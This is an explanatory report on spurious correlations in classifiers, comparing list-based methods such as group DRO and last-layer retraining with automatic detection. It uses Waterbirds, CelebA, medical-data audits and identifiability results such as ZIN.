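# Detecting spurious features automatically, compared with methods that need a list of them in advance

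## Spurious features, groups and what a method must be told

A spurious feature is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in a model's training data but is irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on one can score well while that correlation holds, but fails when it breaks. For example, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues, describes how some neural networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays depended on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. "Shortcut learning" and "the Clever Hans effect" are other names for much the same problem.

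Methods for dealing with spurious features differ in how much a person has to know beforehand. List-based methods start from features that someone has already named as suspect. Automatic detection works without such a list and tries to find the spurious feature, or the examples on which it misleads the model.

### The Waterbirds example

The usual test case is an artificial one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they placed about 95% of each kind on its matching background, which gave 4,795 images:

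| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a model ignores the bird and answers "landbird" when the background is land and "waterbird" when it is water. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on the other 240, which are all the images of landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Someone who looked only at the overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect this failure.

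The class is the answer the model should give, which in this table is the kind of bird. An attribute is a named and labelled variable that records a possible spurious feature, here whether the background is land or water. A group is the set of examples that share one class and one attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups, and the two with 184 and 56 images are its minority groups. The core feature is what the task is really about, here the bird's own appearance.

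Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model f that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total between them. Worst-group accuracy removes that weighting from the evaluation. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, define it as the lowest accuracy over all pairs of a class y and an attribute value a:

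worst-group accuracy of f = min over (y, a) of P( f(x) = y, given class y and attribute a )

If the proportions of the groups later change but accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot drop below this number. For the background-only model, this number is zero.

Real networks do better than that, but their worst-group accuracy is still low. The standard model that Sagawa and colleagues trained scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted their average to match the training proportions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports only 85.8% overall for a standard model, with 99.7% on landbirds on land, 77.8% on landbirds on water, 57.3% on waterbirds on land and 93.6% on waterbirds on water. Weighting those four figures by the training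 counts gives an average of 97.0%, so the two models perform similarly.

The failure doesn't show up on the training images either. Sagawa and colleagues' model classified at least 99.9% of those images correctly even in its worst group. According to Kumar, the network classifies most images by one shared rule and memorises the exceptions one at a time, which doesn't help it classify a new image of a waterbird in a forest.

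### Why networks take the easier cue

The bird predicts the label better than the background does, and a network with enough capacity could use it. Networks rely on the background partly because they learn it first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after one pass through the data, the model's test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what a model would get by using only the background.

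Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that networks can rely on a simple feature and ignore complex ones that are equally predictive. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it, and built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In one image version, every picture stacked a handwritten zero or one on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. To test which part a network used, they shuffled one part across examples so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but stayed essentially the same when they shuffled the photographs. In their synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well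 than the others.

Simplicity in that sense is hard to measure in a photograph. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied the two separately. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and when the gap in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Size alone can make a feature more available. Given images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, and in a photograph of a bird the background usually covers more pixels than the bird.

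The number of examples in each cluster matters too. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on clustered data and found that features tied to larger clusters are learned faster and still weigh more in the output after training has converged. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, but they count only reliance beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier. In Lim and colleagues' analysis, the best linear fit itself favours the larger clusters. This happens because examples vary within each cluster, and the effect disappears when that variation is very small.

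Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put simplicity and predictive power into one formula. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, where a candidate model p costs

L(p) + N × D(p)

bits. L(p) is the length of the model's own description, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A background rule has a small L and a larger D; a rule about beaks and feet is the other way round. With few examples the background rule is cheaper. The bird rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D, so if it takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. More varied training data brings the switch forward, because the background rule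 then predicts less well.

Under the same formula, a learner picks up some complicated but very predictive spurious cues, such as a large set of watermarks that each have to be memorised, only when it has a great deal of data. In experiments on coloured and watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that trained networks followed the predicted sequence. A detector that treats whatever the network learns first as the spurious feature would miss such a cue.

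### Four other benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The version of CivilComments used in *WILDS* (2020) has 450,000 comments that crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for mentions of demographic identities. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with contradiction. Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to classify whether each digit is below five. Colour is more strongly correlated with the label than shape is.

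CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI are less like Waterbirds than their frequent use alongside it suggests, because guessing the label from the spurious feature alone is little or no better than always giving the same answer. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the group counts. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time. In CivilComments, about 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest, so the best guess is "not toxic" whether or not a comment mentions one. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of pairs contain one, so a rule based on negation alone is right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a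 constant answer.

So on these three datasets, a model cannot do the task using the attribute alone, as it can with the background in Waterbirds, but the attribute can still bias its decisions enough to do harm. Sagawa and colleagues' standard CelebA model, for example, had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% on its worst group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, lists spurious correlation as a type of shift in Waterbirds and CelebA but not in MultiNLI or CivilComments. For those two it lists attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are much rarer than others. Waterbirds is therefore an easy test for a detector that looks for a feature that nearly determines the label.

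Colored MNIST differs from Waterbirds in that its spurious feature, colour, predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that reads the digit's shape perfectly gets 75% accuracy.

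### What a person has to supply

A claim that a method needs "no group information" may refer to the attribute's name, to attribute labels on the training examples, or to attribute labels on the examples used for tuning.

Anyone who can name the background as a spurious feature has already thought of it as a possible problem. A list-based method also needs to know which examples have the feature, and how much work that takes depends on the data. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues produced every attribute label by searching for four words. In Waterbirds, the labels came from the way the dataset was constructed. CivilComments needed several crowdworkers per comment, and manual annotation is often infeasible for many safety-critical uses, according to Delzer and Bender (2026) in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. The name is therefore sometimes nearly all that a list-based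 method needs for text, but for images, labelling the examples may take much more work than naming the feature.

Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, needs an attribute label for every training example. Deep feature reweighting needs these labels only on a smaller held-out set, which it uses to refit the network's last layer with the groups balanced.

Group labels used for tuning are the easiest to overlook. Every method has settings, such as when to stop training, and researchers choose them by comparing candidates on a validation set. If they pick the candidate with the best worst-group accuracy, someone must have labelled the groups in that set, and so must already have known what the spurious attribute was. LaBonte and colleagues' comparison table lists Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an early model gets wrong, as using no group annotations,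 but they note in the caption that all but two of the methods compared use a small set of annotations for model selection. Kumar makes the same complaint about methods that rely on signals from early training, because choosing the epoch requires the supervision they were designed to avoid. Yang and colleagues therefore ran their benchmark with attributes known in training and validation, in validation only, and in neither.

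The validation set can carry extra information. In Waterbirds, it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the far larger training set, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced it. They warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### What detection returns

The simplest output of a detection method is a set of flagged examples, images or texts on which the spurious correlation seems to fail. This is enough for retraining with more weight on those examples, but it does not identify the feature. An example may also be flagged for other reasons, such as a wrong label, and Waterbirds has some wrong labels. Spectral relevance analysis also returns sets of examples. It computes a heatmap for each image, showing the regions behind the model's decision, and then clusters the heatmaps. A person has to work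 out what each cluster has in common.

Other methods return a direction inside the network, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when the feature is present. Concept activation vectors are the best-known form. A correction method such as ClArC (class artifact compensation) can then remove the component along that direction from the network's representation of every input. According to Delzer and Bender, ClArC needs group labels for at least some examples, so a method can use a direction without having detected the feature automatically. When a method does find directions without labels, someone still has to interpret them.

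A feature described in words is the easiest output for a person to judge. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which looks for unexpected associations in models that match images to text, returned "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt" among its candidates for the concept "person" in one image collection. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) translates features inside an image classifier into nameable concepts, such as graffiti for the class "freight car". For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) pairs each description with a short executable rule that is true or false of any input. Running the rule over the training set produces the group labels that a list-based method needs. Turning flagged examples into a description requires further interpretation.

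| Family | Example | What a person must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the worst group | Group DRO | Attribute name; attribute labels on all training examples and on tuning examples | A retrained model |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | Deep feature reweighting | Attribute name; attribute labels on a held-out set, part of it for tuning | The same network with a new last layer |
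| Flagging by errors | Just Train Twice | Attribute name and labels, for the tuning examples only | Flagged examples, then a retrained model |
| Clustering of explanations | Spectral relevance analysis | No attribute in advance; an interpretation of the clusters afterwards | Sets of examples with similar heatmaps |
| Concept directions | ClArC | Attribute name; attribute labels on some examples | A direction, then a corrected model |
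| Features proposed by a language model | UNMASK | No attribute name or labels | Features in words, with executable rules |

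## Methods that start from a list of attributes

Suppose someone suspects that the background is a spurious feature and has labelled it on every Waterbirds training image. The simplest way to use those labels is to give the rare groups more weight in training.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Group reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its group:

weight of group g = 1 / (number of groups × share of g in the training data)

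Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 images, or 1.17%, so their weight is 1 / (4 × 0.0117) = 21.4. The same sum for all four groups gives:

| Group | Images | Share | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 0.34 | 1,199 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.84% | 6.52 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.17% | 21.41 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 1.13 | 1,199 |

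Each group now has a quarter of the total weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The rule that uses only the background was 95% accurate when every image counted equally, but with these weights it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Drawing training examples from the four groups with equal probability has the same effect on average.

Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding data. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land and a random 56 from each of the other three groups, which leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists worst-group accuracies for subsampling of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, against 74.9% and 46.9% for standard training.

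Reweighting is less dependable. Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI. They searched more settings here than for the 60.0% and 41.1% quoted earlier. On MultiNLI, training seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others. The weights depend only on how rare a group is, even though a rare group may be easy to fit.

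### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights by loss instead. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on the training examples in g)

To do this, Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight q for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeat four steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
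2. Multiply that group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide every q by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's q.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25 each, η is 0.1, and the model has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. That group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305, and rescaling brings it to 0.289 and the others to 0.237. A group that the model classifies well has a loss near zero, so its weight gradually falls. An earlier algorithm picked only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Updating the weights adds less than 5% to the training time.

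If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights can give the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for them such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. The best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighted average of the two losses has its minimum at a value that fits one point well and leaves a loss of 1.0 on the other.

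Like reweighting, group DRO does little once the network fits every training example. Reweighting a loss of zero leaves it at zero, and the largest of the four group losses, which group DRO minimizes, is also zero. Standard training already classifies almost all of the worst group's training images correctly, so there is little left to improve under the group DRO objective. With default settings, group DRO had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst CelebA group, the same as standard training.

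Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or used a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared network weights to the loss. The usual λ is 0.0001; they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Worst-group test accuracy, with standard training before the slash and group DRO after it, was:

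| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, the same restriction makes standard training worse and group DRO much better. A network that cannot fit everything must get some training examples wrong, and with standard training those errors fall on the small groups because they hardly affect the average. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on the training images in the worst Waterbirds group was 35.7% with standard training and 97.5% with group DRO.

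Models still generalise less well on small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

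### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network with the group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is usually unnecessary, because standard training already produces good features for the bird and the only problem is that they get too little weight in the final layer.

Their evidence comes from networks trained on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

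| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row had no training images of birds on the wrong background, but it recognised birds about as well as the other networks when the background was removed. This may be partly because these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

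Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a similar test without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. But a linear classifier fitted to the networks' internal features could identify the lower picture well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the lower picture was a car or a truck, the classifier did well only if the digit matched the label 99% of the time or less. So a network can represent a feature that it hardly uses, although a shortcut that is simple enough and perfectly reliable may still keep it from learning a complex feature.

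They also found that a Waterbirds network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This makes it plausible to reduce the background's contribution without changing the bird's.

Deep feature reweighting first trains a network in the standard way, without group labels. It then replaces the last layer with a logistic regression, fitted on the network's fixed features using a held-out set in which all groups have the same size. For Waterbirds, the smallest of the four validation groups has 133 images, so each fit uses 4 × 133 = 532 images. This is few compared with the number of features, so Kirichenko and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They also average ten fits on different random subsets. They tune only the strength of the penalty, using half of the validation set, and then refit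 on all of it.

They found that refitting on the training images works significantly less well than refitting on held-out data. One likely reason is that the network has memorised its rare training images, so their features are a poor guide to the features of new images.

The worst-group accuracies that they report are:

| Method | Group labels on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
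|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Deep feature reweighting roughly matches group DRO with far fewer labels and much less computation. Its small lead on Waterbirds calls for some caution because it trains its last layer on the extra images of waterbirds on land in the validation set, while group DRO uses them only for tuning.

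The approach also requires the features it reweights to be present at the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard one followed shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with the texture removed, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

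### Removing a concept direction

Another option is to remove the spurious feature from the classifier's input and leave the classifier unchanged. This requires knowing where in the network the feature is.

A concept activation vector estimates the direction that represents a feature in a layer's activations. Delzer and Bender describe running images with and without the feature through the network up to a chosen layer, then training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary. All the images should come from one class. If most images with water showed waterbirds and most without it showed landbirds, the vector would capture a mixture of water and waterbird.

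Noise can tilt a classifier's weights away from the concept, so Delzer and Bender prefer to use the covariance between activations and the feature's label, divided by the label's variance, instead of the weights. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the average activation on examples with the feature minus the average on examples without it.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used such vectors to correct trained networks. Deleting the affected training images would be simpler, but it also deletes whatever useful information they contain, and retraining from scratch can be expensive. Their projective variant of ClArC instead inserts an extra step after the chosen layer. If a is an image's activation vector, v the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and z the average activation of images without the feature, the step replaces a with

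h(a) = (I − v vᵀ) a + v vᵀ z = a − [v · (a − z)] v

The method measures how far the image lies from the point z along the direction v and subtracts that amount along v. For example, in two dimensions with v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), an image at a = (5, 3) is 4 units from z along v, so it moves to (1, 3). Every image ends up with the same coordinate along v, so the later layers can no longer use that coordinate to tell images apart.

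The augmentative variant uses the same formula, but z is the average of images that have the feature. Every image then appears to contain the feature, so it no longer distinguishes the classes, and some further training lets the later layers adapt. The projective variant can sometimes work without this training. During any further training, the layers before the projection must stay fixed, or the network may start representing the feature along a different direction.

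The projection removes everything along v, including any part of the core feature that lies in that direction. If the core feature is at an angle θ to v, a fraction sin θ of it remains, which is 87% at 60 degrees and only half at 30 degrees. Delzer and Bender warn that the two directions may well overlap when the dataset is small or the network's representations are entangled. The projection also changes images without the spurious feature, so the model can misclassify images it used to get right. It is the same for every class, even though a feature that is spurious for one class may be valid evidence for another. Choosing a different layer can reduce the overlap, but finding a good one may take a lot of tuning.

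A later variant, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model further with a penalty on how sensitive its output is to movement along v. According to Delzer and Bender, it generally performs better than the two projections.

### Auditing a list before training

In the methods described so far, someone has already decided which attribute is the problem. Medical datasets often record many attributes for each patient and image, and most of them may be harmless. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with skin-cancer photographs from two clinics. One clinic treated mainly high-risk patients, the other was a general practice, and they used different cameras. One of them also regularly placed a ruler in the picture to track growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New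 tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives on images with these markings.

G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, gives each recorded attribute two scores and ranks the attributes by risk before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an extension of *Data AUDIT* (2023), which worked only on images.

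Utility measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It is their mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A). In Waterbirds, the uncertainty about the class is 0.78 bits, and knowing the background reduces it to 0.24 bits. The utility is therefore 0.54 bits, about 69% of its maximum.

Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. G-AUDIT trains a separate network to predict the attribute, always tests it on held-out examples, and computes the mutual information between its predictions and the attribute's true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, since a model must be able to detect an attribute to exploit it.

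When the label influences the input, as when a disease changes a scan, a network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains a separate attribute predictor within each class. It does not split the data by class when the input influences the label, because looking within a class can then create false associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general.

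Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

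The three riskiest attributes describe how the image was made. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original height and width from other traces. The researchers suggest that these attributes are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but does not help predict the label in this dataset, so it is not useful to a model as a shortcut.

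The utilities look tiny beside that of the Waterbirds background, on a scale where a perfect match with the label scores 1. To measure how much harm such weak correlations could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the images and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the trained models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities in the table, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. The test approximates a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and rarely reverse completely.

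The health-record test used 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins clinical notes. The task was to judge whether a phrase such as "the patient claims" carried a stigmatising meaning, in three categories: credibility and obstinacy, compliance, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two categories, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these records were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. For credibility and obstinacy, all three attributes had low utility.

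Drenkow and colleagues also checked detectability against trained models, using 34,386 intensive-care records. Attributes with high detectability tended to be easier to recover from the internal features of a network trained to predict death (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of predictor). This supports the ranking, but a network may encode an attribute without relying on it, so someone still has to test the audit's hypotheses on a model. The audit also cannot score an attribute that nobody recorded, such as the presence of a ruler.

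### Labelling only a few examples

Even group DRO may not need attribute labels for every example. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labels the attribute for a small set of examples, trains a network to infer it for the rest, and then runs group DRO on the inferred groups.

The network learns from the labelled examples and from its own confident predictions on unlabelled ones. With a single confidence threshold, this process favours the majority groups, because the network becomes confident about them first. Nam and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about the same number of examples. On CelebA with 5% of the validation labels, blond men made up 0.68% of the examples used with a single threshold and 29.5% with separate thresholds.

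With attribute labels for the whole validation set, the method reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Group DRO with attribute labels for the whole training set reached 89.2% in the same experiments. With a tenth of the validation labels, the method reached 88.9%, although its attribute predictor learned from only 58 labelled images, six of them from the smallest group. With a twentieth, it reached 87.1% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with all the training labels reached 88.5%. On the two text datasets, cutting the validation labels to a twentieth lowered worst-group accuracy by less than half a point.

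Those 58 images came from the validation set, which was artificially balanced. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.17% of the training data, so someone would have to label about 500 random training images to find six of them. CelebA gives a more realistic idea of the effort. A twentieth of its validation set was 993 labelled faces, of which eight were blond men. The predictor got the gender of 75.7% of blond men right, so about a quarter of this smallest group had the wrong group label, but group DRO still worked well.

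### What the labels cost

Nam and colleagues expect attribute labels to cost more than ordinary ones, because the annotator has to understand both the class and the spurious attribute. Confidentiality can also limit who can label the data. The Johns Hopkins notes contain identifiable information, so Drenkow and colleagues cannot share them outside their team. Other researchers therefore cannot check the published findings on the original notes, although they can run the code on their own data.

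Many attributes also have no natural categories. For features such as colour or object size, Delzer and Bender had to choose arbitrarily which values would count as having the feature. G-AUDIT divides age into five-year bands. In the intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues combined or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, including Guatemalan and Honduran ethnicity, so a problem that affects only one of these categories can't be detected. In CivilComments, a comment can mention several identities and so belong to several groups at once. For training, Nam and colleagues reduced the eight identities to whether a comment mentions any of them, although the evaluation still covers each one separately.

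Even a well-defined attribute may not be spurious. Anders and colleagues note that whether it is often depends on expert knowledge and on how people expect the model to behave. For example, age predicts malignancy in the skin-lesion data. A dermatologist might consider it a legitimate risk factor or a result of which patients the clinics happened to photograph. Group DRO would reduce the model's reliance on age in either case.

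## What the data alone can and cannot reveal

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting depend on a person to specify which attribute is spurious. An automatic method starts with only the inputs and their labels, which are not enough to identify the spurious features, however many examples there are. Every automatic method therefore also relies on an assumption about how spurious features differ from core ones.

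### Two features that look the same

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give a small example. Their inputs are graphs, meaning networks of linked points such as molecules, and each graph has a core piece and a spurious piece. The data come from two environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions, such as at two hospitals. The core piece agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments. The spurious piece agrees 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. For a given label the two pieces vary independently, so the examples divide up like this:

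| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces agree with the label | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the core piece agrees | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only the spurious piece agrees | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither agrees | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In the pooled data, each piece agrees with the label 80% of the time, and swapping "core" and "spurious" in the table leaves the last column unchanged. A second dataset in which the two pieces exchanged roles would therefore produce the same column, so any algorithm that succeeds on one dataset must fail on the other. Collecting more pooled examples would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

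Environment labels, which record where each example came from, make it possible to tell the two pieces apart. When agreement with the label is computed separately for each environment, one piece stays at 80%, while the other is at 90% in one environment and 70% in the other. The spurious piece is then the one whose relation to the label changes. This relies on a slightly different definition of a core feature from the one used so far, because the feature's relation to the label must now be the same in every environment. Researchers in this area call such features invariant.

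### The ZIN theorem

The problem remains even when one feature predicts the label better than the other. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) consider pooled data in which feature A agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature B 85%. A may be the core feature, with B agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or B may be the core feature, with A agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled data, so the stronger feature could be either core or spurious.

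Their theorem generalises this to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels in which the spurious features are related to the label. Another process can generate the same distribution with different core features, including some that were spurious in the first process. No method that uses only inputs and labels can distinguish the two processes.

Lin and colleagues also tested this on images. They built a counterpart to Colored MNIST called MCOLOR, in which colour is the core feature and the digit's shape is spurious, with the same pooled percentages as above. In both test sets the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. One of the methods they compared, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses environment labels to look for features on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. Test accuracies were:

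| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature only | not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Standard training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL, which the report takes apart below, would look like a success to anyone who tried only Colored MNIST.

### How much extra information is enough

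Full environment labels are more than a method needs. Lin and colleagues show that some other recorded variable Z, such as the time or place of collection, can be enough. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a rule ρ that uses Z to divide the examples into environments. It trains the model to minimise

average loss + λ × sum over environments k of (loss of the shared classifier in k − loss of the best separate classifier for k)

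while choosing ρ to make the second term as large as possible. If the model uses a feature whose meaning changes between environments, a separate classifier for each will do better than the shared one, and the model pays a penalty.

This finds the core features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions, such as a model flexible enough to fit the data:

1. H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features) for every rule ρ. Once the core features are known, Z adds no information about the label.
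2. For every spurious feature s, some rule ρ makes H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, ρ(Z)) greater than a positive constant. The relation between s and the label has to vary with Z.

In the graph example, let Z be the environment. In the pooled data, the uncertainty about the label is 0.722 bits given either the core piece or the spurious piece. The only difference between the two features is that knowing Z lowers the uncertainty given the spurious piece by 0.047 bits, to 0.675 bits, and leaves the uncertainty given the core piece unchanged.

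The conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If the first fails, the method drops some core features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. Z therefore can't be the label or a direct cause or effect of it. It also can't be a unique identifier for each example, because that would allow a division of the data that makes even a core feature look unstable.

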